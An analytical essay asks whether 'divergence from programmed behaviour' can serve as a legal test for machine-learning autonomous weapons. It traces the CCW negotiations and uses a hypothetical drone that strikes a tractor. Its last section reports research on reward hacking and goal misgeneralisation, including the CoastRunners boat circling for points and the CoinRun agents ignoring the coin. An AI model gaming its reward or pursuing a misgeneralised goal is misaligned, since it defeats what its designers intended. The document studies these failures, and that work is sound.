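# Can Divergence from Programmed Behaviour Serve as a Legal Test for Machine-Learning Systems?

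## The proposed rule and the systems it would cover

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some are old and simple, such as mines. Others carry cameras and software that has learned from examples what a tank looks like. Governments have held formal talks on these weapons since 2014, and they still disagree about whether new international rules are needed and which weapons, if any, states should give up altogether. Some proposals would settle the second question with a rule that no state may use an autonomous weapon capable of diverging from its programmed behaviour.

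The proposed rule appeals to drafters because it seems to separate a tool from a machine that acts on its own, a distinction many people already make. Cottier (2023), in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, distinguished lethal autonomous weapons from automatic systems, whose process is programmed in advance "so that their action is totally predictable". In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher level intent and direction", and allowed that its individual actions might not be predictable. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, quotes this definition and criticises it on the grounds that such a machine would need something close to general intelligence, so the definition would miss the weapons states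 were likely to build.

The rule's other attraction concerns responsibility. The law of war binds states and people, not machines. When a weapon follows its program, whoever programmed or launched it can be held responsible for the result, but a weapon that departs from its program seems to break that link. The rule is also short, and it appears to require no negotiation over ranges, weights or speeds.

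Many modern weapons fit neither of the rule's categories, because people fix every detail of their software before launch but nobody can fully predict what it will do.

### Written rules and fitted parameters

A programmer could write the firing rule for a gun that defends a ship against missiles in a single line: if an object is closing on the ship at more than 250 metres a second and is less than two kilometres away, fire. Anyone who reads code can find that line, work out what the gun should do about an object closing at 240 metres a second, and check afterwards whether it did so. Hand-written software often goes wrong because of bugs, faulty sensors and situations that nobody thought of, but its behaviour can still be compared with what the programmer wrote.

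Nobody knows how to write a rule by hand that recognises an armoured vehicle from the air. The computer receives a picture as a grid of perhaps several million numbers, and no short formula over those numbers distinguishes a tank from a combine harvester. Engineers therefore collect and label pictures, and an automatic procedure fits a rule to them. The result is a learned system, meaning one whose behaviour comes mainly from numerical parameters fitted to data and only in small part from handwritten rules.

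The fitting procedure is training. Write x for a picture and θ for the whole list of parameters, which may run to many millions of numbers. From these the system computes a score f(x; θ) between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 stands for "armoured vehicle". Each training picture x_i has a label y_i, which is 1 if the picture shows an armoured vehicle and 0 if it does not. Training usually begins with random parameters and adjusts them in small steps to shrink the average error over all n pictures:

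L(θ) = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(x_i; θ), y_i)

Here the loss is a number that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. The engineers stop training when the average loss is low enough, and the result is a list of numbers, called parameters. Researchers can sometimes work out afterwards what a group of parameters responds to, but no engineer put that response there, and the list contains no line about tractors.

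The training distribution is the range of situations the pictures came from and how often each one occurs. It might be mostly open country in summer, with a few makes of tank and hardly any farms. Because L(θ) is an average over pictures from that distribution, a low value is decent evidence that the average score will also be low for more pictures of the same sort. But it puts almost no limit on the score for any single picture, especially one of a kind the engineers never collected.

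A learned system can still have a specification, a written statement of what it must and must not do. For example, it may be required to strike armoured vehicles and never civilian ones. Engineers consult the specification when they choose pictures, assign labels and set pass marks for tests, and it shapes the parameters only through those choices. The code for the ship's gun can be nearly the same text as its specification, but the tank recogniser's parameters are a different kind of object from its specification, and there is no general method for deriving one from the other.

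When the learning stops also matters. A system has frozen parameters if θ stays fixed while the system is in use. The recogniser in flight is then the same mathematical function as the one in the laboratory, and it gives the same picture the same score, apart from small differences in computer arithmetic. In online learning, the parameters keep changing during use, so the system may respond differently at the end of a mission than at the start.

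People who worry about a weapon "diverging" often have online learning in mind. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps to develop the law of war, shares this concern. Its 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, warns of machine learning that alters how a weapon functions after an attack has begun, so that it applies force in ways its user did not foresee. But the ICRC also objects to opacity itself. It argues that launching a weapon amounts to "blind firing" if users cannot understand, predict or explain what the weapon will do, and freezing the parameters does not make them any easier to read. Its list of weapons likely to be unpredictable includes those that incorporate machine learning, with no exception for frozen ones.

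That is probably too broad. Engineers can test a frozen recogniser on a hundred thousand pictures and know that the version they tested is the one that will fly. With online learning they can't know even that, because the system can keep changing after the test. Still, the ICRC is right that freezing doesn't remove every source of surprise, since a frozen recogniser may respond unexpectedly to a picture that nobody tested.

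### The talks in Geneva

The main forum for these questions is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 UN treaty whose protocols prohibit or restrict particular weapons, including blinding lasers and incendiaries. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces how the subject reached the CCW. A UN special rapporteur warned about "lethal robotic technology" in 2010. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a treaty ban in 2012, and another special rapporteur urged national moratoriums in 2013. Later that year, Brazil and France suggested a meeting of experts, and the treaty's members agreed to convene one. Experts met from 2014 to 2016, after which the members set up a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

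In 2019 the GGE adopted eleven guiding principles, including that existing law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Its latest mandate, for 2024 to 2026, was to formulate by consensus the elements of a possible instrument. Its chair has kept a running draft of these elements, known as the rolling text. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to two more years of talks (Reuters, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

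Much of the discussion now assumes a "two-tier" structure, which Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* as a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war, combined with limits and requirements for all others. The structure has wide support. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Brazil delivered for 42 states, endorsed a draft based on it. The UN Secretary-General's version, which the UN's disarmament research institute summarises (UNIDIR, 2026), would prohibit LAWS that no human controls or oversees and that nobody could use lawfully, and would regulate the rest. A group of European states, whose proposal Cottier backed, would class as unlawful any LAWS that operate wholly outside human control and a responsible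 chain of command.

Despite agreement on the structure, states still dispute which weapons and uses belong under the prohibition, as Bruun and colleagues note. A ban on weapons that cannot comply with the law mostly restates what the law already forbids, and it leaves each state to judge its own arsenal. To make the ban more definite, a drafter needs a property of the machine that outsiders could in principle look for. "Capable of diverging" sounds like such a property. Whether it is one matters a great deal, because a weapon judged to have it would be banned outright, however carefully its owner would have used it.

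### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armed conflict is fought, already restricts these weapons. The ICRC sets out the main rules in its position paper, and a few of them come up repeatedly in arguments about divergence.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Tanks and warships generally qualify by their nature. A civilian van that soldiers have borrowed to reach the front qualifies only while they are using it, and that condition is hard to express as a pattern a sensor can match.

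The law also forbids both indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in the normal or expected circumstances of its use, its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. An attack can be indiscriminate even when the weapon is not. In the ICRC's example, a commander activates an autonomous weapon against enemy troop carriers although civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes too.

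Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand rather than on the actual damage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce the harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. According to the ICRC, a built-in safety feature such as automatic self-deactivation does not fulfil this duty by itself.

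Finally, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review any new weapon they develop or acquire, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A modification that alters the weapon's function or effects requires a new review. The ICRC considers that this includes changes caused by machine learning if they affect how the weapon selects or engages targets. A weapon with online learning could therefore change enough during a mission to need a new review.

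All of these duties fall on people, whether the reviewer, the commander or the user, and depend on what those people could foresee and control. None depends on whether a machine kept to its program. This matters because a weapon can do terrible harm while following its program exactly. The ICRC counts contact mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. An anti-personnel mine works exactly as its maker intended when a child steps on it, yet most states banned such mines in 1997. A divergence rule would therefore add a new test to the law, and it would need to be justified as an addition to the existing ones.

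### A drone, a box and a tractor

UNIDIR has published a compendium of air, land and naval scenarios to help states think through the existing law. A single invented scenario is enough here to keep the argument concrete.

The weapon is a loitering drone, which circles over an area, searches for a target and dives into the target to destroy it. Cottier considered weapons of roughly this kind the most likely early autonomous weapons, and the ICRC says some loitering munitions already in use fit its definition. This drone carries a camera and a recogniser that was trained as described above to pick out armoured vehicles and whose parameters are frozen. The rest of its software is hand-written. One piece keeps the drone inside a set of map coordinates, another runs a clock, and a third starts the dive when the recogniser's score passes 0.9.

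A commander sends the drone to search a 10 km by 10 km area for 30 minutes. The target type, area and duration are its mission parameters, the limits a commander sets for one use of a weapon. Nobody confirms the target before the drone dives. The drone therefore fits the working description of a LAWS in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which can cover a weapon even if a person has set the parameters of its targets.

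This drone is a favourable case for applying the rule to a machine-learning weapon. It does not learn in flight, is meant to target only objects that are military by nature, and operates in a bounded area for a short time. The ICRC would like to see these limits on targets, area and duration in any autonomous weapon that states continue to use. If the rule is hard to apply here, it will be harder to apply to a swarm or to a weapon that retrains itself in flight.

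Suppose that, eleven minutes into a flight, the camera picks up a tractor beside a hedge, half under a tarpaulin, with a long metal attachment pointing forward. The recogniser's score is 0.94. The drone dives and destroys the tractor, well inside both the box and the 30 minutes. Afterwards the engineers find no bug or damaged part. When they run the same picture through the same parameters on a bench, the score is 0.94 again.

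On another day, an identical drone crosses the eastern edge of its box in the 22nd minute. It searches the fields beyond for four minutes, then flies back without attacking anything. Wind may have carried it over the line, an enemy may have fed it a false satellite position, or the navigation code may contain a mistake.

Existing law can address the tractor strike. On the ICRC's reading, the attack was indiscriminate if the commander could reasonably have expected farm vehicles in the box to set off the drone, regardless of what the engineers found in bench tests. The drone's excursion over the eastern fields raises the question of whether the commander adequately controlled where it could strike, even though it hit nothing there.

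The proposed rule is harder to apply to either flight. One lawyer could call the tractor strike a divergence because nobody wanted an attack on farm machinery, while another could disagree because the drone's output followed exactly from its parameters. The drone that left its box broke a limit that a person had written down, but if the enemy had falsified its position, its code may still have run as written. The answer in both cases depends on whether "programmed behaviour" means the code and parameters, the specification or the commander's order, and the one-sentence rule does not define the term.

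## How negotiators on autonomous weapons have worded the prohibition

The divergence rule has no official text that lawyers could consult when they disagree about its wording. The phrase "capable of diverging" does not appear in the GGE on LAWS rolling text of 18 December 2025. In *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written for UNIDIR, Anand and Puscas (2023) compared ten earlier state proposals, and none of the bans they describe depends on whether a system departs from its program.

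The phrase is better understood as shorthand for several related proposals. All of them address the fear that a weapon will do something its users did not choose, but their legal wording differs considerably, and the wording determines which weapons a state would have to give up.

### Proposals from 2021 and 2022

China came closest to proposing a rule about divergence. In a July 2022 working paper, it proposed that states prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones. Anand and Puscas list five basic characteristics of the unacceptable group. Such a weapon carries a lethal payload and operates without human intervention or control throughout its task. Nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". It also evolves, learning on its own from its surroundings and expanding its functions and capabilities to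 a degree "exceeding human expectations".

The evolution criterion is a kind of divergence test, but it compares a weapon's behaviour with what people expected rather than with what they programmed. It also covers only behaviour that results from learning. If a weapon's target-recognition software is fixed before launch and the weapon unexpectedly attacks a tractor, it has not evolved in China's sense, because it learned nothing in flight. China also proposed to ban only weapons with all five characteristics, so a drone that retrained itself every minute would fall outside the ban if its operator could switch it off.

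Requiring all five conditions makes the ban very narrow. A weapon that kills regardless of target is indiscriminate by nature, and existing law already forbids its use. The other four conditions can only shrink that group, so China's list probably covers no weapon that armies may lawfully use today. A treaty based on the list could still add to existing law if it stopped states from making such weapons, and China did suggest a legal instrument modelled on the protocol that bans blinding lasers. China was cautious because it thought that autonomy at some stages of an attack need not make a weapon indiscriminate, and that general bans might undermine states' legitimate defences.

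Chile and Mexico focused on effects. In draft treaty elements first introduced in August 2021, they called for a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot limit as IHL requires and cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. (This is UNIDIR's condensed version, so the original may not require both conditions.) "Explain" is the hardest requirement to meet. After the tractor strike, the engineers could reproduce the score of 0.94 repeatedly but could not explain why that picture produced it. On a strict reading, the ban would cover nearly every weapon that chooses targets with a learned recogniser. "Sufficiently" softens this, but somebody must then decide how much explanation is enough.

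The same draft would have required human operators to take precautions so that a weapon cannot change its mission parameters without human validation. This was an early form of a clause that has lasted much longer.

France and Germany made human control their test. Their outline of September 2021 would prohibit lethal weapons that operate outside a responsible human chain of command and control, and in July 2022 they joined Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a similar proposal, which Cottier later backed. Few real weapons would fail this test, because it is hard to think of an army that would want a weapon outside its own chain of command. The tank-hunting drone would pass, since a commander chose its target type, area and 30-minute window, and the Franco-German outline allows a machine to perform some of the calculations involved in identifying a target, up to the point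 of engagement.

The seven states put their more demanding language in the part on regulation. Under this language, people should have enough assurance that a weapon, once activated, will "act in a foreseeable manner" to determine that its actions conform to the law, the rules of engagement and the intentions of its commanders and operators. This is close to a divergence rule, but it places a duty on people and names the baselines for judging divergence. The states also wanted commanders and operators to be able to predict the weapon's behaviour beforehand and explain it afterwards, and a human to approve any substantial change to the mission's parameters.

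Eight states, among them Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, went further and drafted a complete treaty text in July 2022, called Protocol VI because the CCW already has five protocols. It would prohibit weapons whose autonomous functions are designed to be used for attacks outside "meaningful human control", as well as weapons that cannot distinguish between civilians, enemy combatants, and soldiers who are out of the fight because of wounds or surrender. The bans would cover production, possession and transfer as well as use. But the word "designed" points to the maker's purpose, so a drone that slips out of human control by accident does not obviously fall under the control clause.

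Countries that opposed new binding rules used some of the same vocabulary as those that wanted them. In March 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed non-binding principles, including that states should develop autonomous weapons so that people can anticipate and control their effects in attacks, as distinction and proportionality require. A month later 23 states, including Austria, Mexico and Switzerland, wanted to prohibit or regulate weapons that are not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal requirements. The two groups disagreed less about whether these weapons should be predictable and controllable than about whether a treaty should require it.

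### The rolling text of December 2025

Much of this language appears in the chair's rolling text. The GGE on LAWS version of 18 December 2025 begins its prohibitions by restating existing law, under which states may never use LAWS that by nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. It then prohibits using LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances of their use.

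Because the prohibition refers to circumstances, it is a rule about the attack more than the machine. The same drone could be lawful over an empty desert and unlawful over farmland during the harvest. Inspecting the drone would not be enough to determine whether its use is lawful, because that also depends on what is in the target area and what the commander knows about it. On the natural reading, users must be able to both anticipate and control the effects, so the ban applies if they cannot anticipate them, even if a small warhead limits the damage.

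A separate list sets out what states "should" do to keep human judgement and control over the weapons. One item concerns an operation's target types, duration, area and number of engagements. Another, the closest thing in the text to a divergence rule, is that states should ensure a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters without human intervention. The drafters named real-time machine learning as one way this could happen.

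Unlike the one-sentence divergence rule, this clause has a clear baseline, because a commander decides the mission parameters and can write them down. If the drone found no tanks for twenty minutes and then added supply trucks to its target list, or extended its search by half an hour, it would be doing what the clause is meant to prevent.

But neither of the two flights described earlier would breach a rule against modifying limits. The drone that struck the tractor misapplied its target type, which was still "armoured vehicle". The drone that crossed the eastern edge of its box failed to keep to the box's coordinates, which also stayed the same. Such a rule does not cover a weapon that breaks its limits without changing them, and most people who worry about divergence would surely want both covered.

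Online learning creates a harder case. Suppose the drone's recogniser keeps adjusting its parameters during the flight until vans and tractors regularly score above 0.9. The order still specifies armoured vehicles, so formally the system has modified nothing, but in practice it now targets a much wider class of objects. The mention of machine learning suggests that the drafters wanted to cover this case, but the wording leaves unclear whether a target type is the label in the order or the set of objects that the weapon will attack.

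Taken together, the wordings test four different things.

| What the wording tests | Examples | The drone with frozen parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The system's nature | The ban in the GGE on LAWS text on inherently indiscriminate weapons; China's "indiscriminate killing"; the Protocol VI ban on weapons that cannot distinguish civilians | Probably allowed, since there are places where users can direct it at tanks alone |
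| Its effects | Chile and Mexico; the "anticipated and limited" ban in the GGE on LAWS text | Depends on where the commander sends it, and for Chile and Mexico also on how much explanation is enough |
| Its ability to change | China's "evolution"; the mission-parameter measure in the GGE on LAWS text | Allowed, because it does not learn or rewrite its orders in flight |
| Human control | The Franco-German outline; the seven-state paper; the Protocol VI ban on attacks outside "meaningful human control" | Allowed if a chain of command is enough; open to argument under "meaningful" control |

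"Capable of diverging" mixes several of these. "Capable" suggests a property of the system that an inspector could establish in a laboratory, while "diverging" suggests change. Yet the tractor strike, the sort of event that makes people want the rule, is a bad effect from a system that did not change. Of the tests in the table, only the one for effects has a good chance of detecting it.

### From the July draft to the September report

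The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, turned the rolling text into a draft report, which he circulated on 7 July 2026. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), the group had one more session, from 31 August to 4 September, to agree on the draft.

The ban on unpredictable effects was now paragraph 32. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it alongside paragraph 39(c), which required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how LAWS operate and function. In the ICRC's view, the two paragraphs together put the law's ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. The pairing makes sense because paragraph 32 concerns what a weapon's users can foresee on the day of an attack, and they can foresee very little unless engineers have already established that the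 weapon behaves in a regular way. Paragraph 39(c) would have required that work during development and throughout the weapon's life. Although it banned nothing, it was the part of the draft closest to what supporters of a divergence rule want.

The mission-parameter measure was in paragraph 36, among the components of human judgement and control. During the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) summarised it as an assurance that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters. This summary is stronger than the December wording because it lacks the word "significantly", though Human Rights Watch may have left the word out only for brevity.

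On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair issued a revised draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of a meeting, records his explanation of the changes. He had deleted a paragraph that, as Austria described it, dealt with manufacturing among other things. The December text had said that states "shall" refrain from making or acquiring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but the chair feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties, so he left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium said they regretted the deletion.

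The chair also softened the earlier text's requirement that states ensure people understand what a weapon can do and what effects to expect. He thought that states could hardly guarantee understanding, so the new version required only that these things "can be understood". He replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material", which he considered clearer, though it is still a matter of degree.

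The main change was the removal of the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of IHL or think that states shared an interpretation of them, but he said the paragraph containing them mattered greatly to many others. He tried to save it by spelling out what the terms meant in this context, but Human Rights Watch (2026) reported after the session that none of the four appeared in the final version. The group had also removed references to design and development, cut the mention of ethical considerations, and narrowed the legal scope from international law as a whole to IHL. Human Rights Watch attributed the weakening to certain states, "including Russia and the United States".

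The objection to the four terms has some force. Engineers can measure reliability only after someone has fixed the task, the conditions and the acceptable failure rate, and "explainable" means little until it is clear who needs the explanation and for what. But IHL already relies on similarly imprecise words. It requires "feasible" precautions and forbids "excessive" incidental harm, and no treaty quantifies either. The lack of an agreed meaning is a reason to work on the terms, but it doesn't show that a rule on unpredictable effects can do without them. Without paragraph 39(c), each state will decide for itself what evidence is enough to show it can anticipate what its weapon will do.

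Paragraph 32 and the mission-parameter measure very likely survived in some form. Türkiye's statement in the United Nations' automatic transcript shows that both were still in the text a few hours before the group adopted it, and neither is on Human Rights Watch's list of losses. The statement also shows how little a state may think it has accepted. Türkiye understood paragraph 32 and the other paragraphs containing "must" as reflecting obligations that states already have. It read the mission-parameter measure, by then paragraph 36(d), as allowing autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorised in advance, including for navigation and self-protection. That is a reasonable reading, but it means the measure restricts almost nothing if a commander authorises very broad parameters at the start.

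One part of the divergence formula, the reference to capability, did reach the final stage, but in a different role. The chair put on record that the working description of a LAWS depends on what a system "is capable of doing", and that the group had considered but not adopted versions based on the purpose of its design or its primary function. A state therefore cannot take a weapon outside the description by arguing that it built the autonomous mode as a secondary feature. But the relevant capability is identifying, selecting and engaging targets, which engineers build in deliberately and can demonstrate on a test range, whereas nobody designs a capability to diverge. A weapon that meets the description merely comes under the group's text, which for most weapons means limits and precautions.

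*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, dates the report's adoption to 4 September. Delegates actually adopted it in the early hours of 5 September, because the chair had proposed stopping the clock so that they could finish.

### New law or existing law

The ICRC told states in August that the draft was good enough to start negotiations but not to become law. It wanted to add a ban on LAWS that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It also wanted to restrict LAWS to targeting objects that are military by nature, a limit in earlier versions that the chair had removed.

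Neither addition mentions how a weapon was programmed. The ICRC defended the second with the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. Like the borrowed van described earlier, the bus may have regained its legal protection by the time the weapon strikes. This argument is good for targets whose status changes, but weaker for the tractor, which was never a military object. The drone was already searching only for objects that are military by nature, and it misidentified the tractor as one.

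Support for a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that called the rolling text a work in progress but a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025) followed that November on behalf of 44 states, including France and Germany, which four years earlier had proposed a framework of measures for states to carry out nationally. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Midway through the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots put the number backing a binding instrument at 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

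These figures measure support for binding rules and are weak evidence of agreement on what the rules should forbid. Switzerland called the revised September draft the minimum substantive basis for continuing. Austria accepted the final report although, in its view, a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria argued that states need legal clarity and should avoid "a myriad of national approaches". Austria also said that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve none of the outstanding issues.

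Russia told the same meeting that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. It also expected these weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. Türkiye said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The United States was less categorical in public, and its delegate said on 3 September that the main task left was to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly whatever was not yet law. China took a position in between, supporting the continued development of rules within the CCW as long as states agreed on them by consensus.

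Paragraph 32 prohibits only what existing law already prohibits, as those who think that law suffices argue. It forbids attacks whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit "as required by IHL", and an attack that fails to meet IHL's requirements is already unlawful. Chile and Mexico disputed the broader claim that existing law is enough. They argued that its basic rules on the use of force assume that a human makes value judgements at the moment of applying force. With an autonomous weapon, the last human judgement may come half an hour before the strike, when the commander presses a button without knowing what the drone will find. Existing law still applies to that commander, but it does not specify how much the commander must know about the recogniser before launch, or what testing must support that knowledge. Paragraph 39(c) would have begun to address that question, and its removal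 weakens the case that states can rely on existing law and the text they have agreed.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva for five days in November. The group had recommended that the conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue, and most of the argument was over one verb.

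*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account, from the standpoint of someone who wanted a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use for disputed words. The text now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday the term "framework protocol" appeared, which hardly anyone in the room seemed able to explain. Later versions would have produced an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

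At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a text under which they would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The conference agreed that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it would be binding or what it would contain. Ziegler (2026) likewise reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

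Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got the non-committal process they wanted, and that states serious about regulation will have to pursue it elsewhere. That may be too pessimistic, since the mandate does not rule out a binding protocol. But the mandate does not require the next two years of talks to produce a prohibition, and under the consensus rule a single state can block one. A government that wants to outlaw weapons "capable of diverging" can propose that wording in Geneva, but it would have to persuade delegations that could not agree in September to keep the word "predictability".

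## What counts as the programmed behaviour of a learned system

A lawyer who wants to show that a weapon diverged has to name the baseline it diverged from. A learned system has at least five candidate baselines: the code and parameters as they stand, the objective used in training, the written specification, the developers' intention, and the commander's intention or mission parameters. These nearly coincide for the ship's gun described earlier but differ for the tank-hunting drone, where the choice of baseline determines whether the tractor strike and the flight over the eastern fields count as divergence.

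### The code and parameters as they stand

In the literal sense, a system's programmed behaviour is whatever its software computes. The system diverges if its output differs from the one its code and parameters produce for that input. The tractor strike was not a divergence, because the bench test reproduced the recogniser's score and the dive followed from that score. The excursion over the eastern fields was not a divergence either. If wind or a false satellite position caused it, the software responded to its inputs as written. If a mistake in the navigation code caused it, the drone was still following its program, which included the mistake.

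Randomness makes no difference. A language model, for example, computes a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random, so two runs on the same input can differ. If r is the random draw, the output is g(x, r; θ). With frozen parameters, the system always produces the same output for a given x and r. An output that appears once in a million runs comes from θ just as much as the most common one does.

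Under this baseline, the rule would cover little beyond problems that can affect any computer, such as a hardware fault that corrupts the drone's memory or an enemy who alters its files. It would not even cover online learning, because the procedure that updates the parameters is itself code. A drafter could close that gap by requiring the parameters at landing to match those at take-off, which engineers could check by comparing two files. The drone that destroyed the tractor would still pass, however, and the requirement is simply a ban on online learning, which a treaty could state more clearly in those words.

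### The training objective

The training objective is the quantity that the training procedure tries to increase or decrease. For the recogniser, it is the average loss L(θ) over the training pictures. The picture of the tractor was not among them, so the strike has no effect on L(θ). Someone could extend the formula to the new picture, with the correct label of 0. Under the loss function that engineers commonly use for such tasks, a score of 0.94 gives a loss of −ln(0.06), or about 2.8, whereas a score of 0.06 would have given a loss of about 0.06. The strike is a divergence by this measure, but every imperfect score is also a small divergence, including many on the training pictures. This baseline does not apply to the excursion, because nobody trained the navigation code.

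A worse problem is that an objective is only a stand-in for what people want. This is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, where a system, usually called an agent, tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

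Researchers call this specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. The specification here is mainly the reward, not a written document that a weapons buyer would sign. If the training objective is the baseline, the circling boat conforms to its programming, and a boat that finished the race with fewer points would fall short of it. A weapon could fail in the same way. A drone whose simulator awarded a point for every hit on a tank might learn to hit the same burning wreck repeatedly, and it would pass a divergence rule based on that objective.

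Better rewards help, but only up to a mathematical limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) calls a stand-in reward unhackable if no change of behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. It proves that if the agent may adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures of actions, a stand-in is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all behaviours identically. Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the set of possible behaviours is finite. A guarantee therefore requires restricting what the system can do, and a drone in an open landscape has a very wide range of possible behaviours.

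A system can also go wrong when its training objective is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skill in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it at random, the agents still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

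An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so the raw success rate can mislead. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a comparison agent in 55.50%, a gap that may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a training method that helps by favouring situations in which the intended goal and its substitute call for different behaviour. But that can work only if the pool of training situations includes some of that kind, and in the tractor example no one had collected pictures of half-covered tractors.

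Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the drone's problem. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the training had not settled which one mattered. The drone's recogniser may likewise have learned to rely on a long metal shape pointing forward, if nearly every training picture with such a shape showed a tank.

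More than one behaviour can satisfy the training objective equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two sets of parameters can perform equally well on the training data but differ elsewhere, and that which set training produces depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers it starts from. Two drones from separate training runs could have the same value of L(θ), yet only one might attack the tractor. It would be odd to say that this drone had diverged from a program it shares with the other.

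Langosco and colleagues also note that an agent that games its reward scores high on it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores low in the new conditions. A rule based on the objective would therefore classify the CoinRun agent as divergent, provided that "the objective" means the reward formula applied to new levels and not the average over the training levels. The rule would still not classify the boat as divergent, because the boat scored high on its reward.

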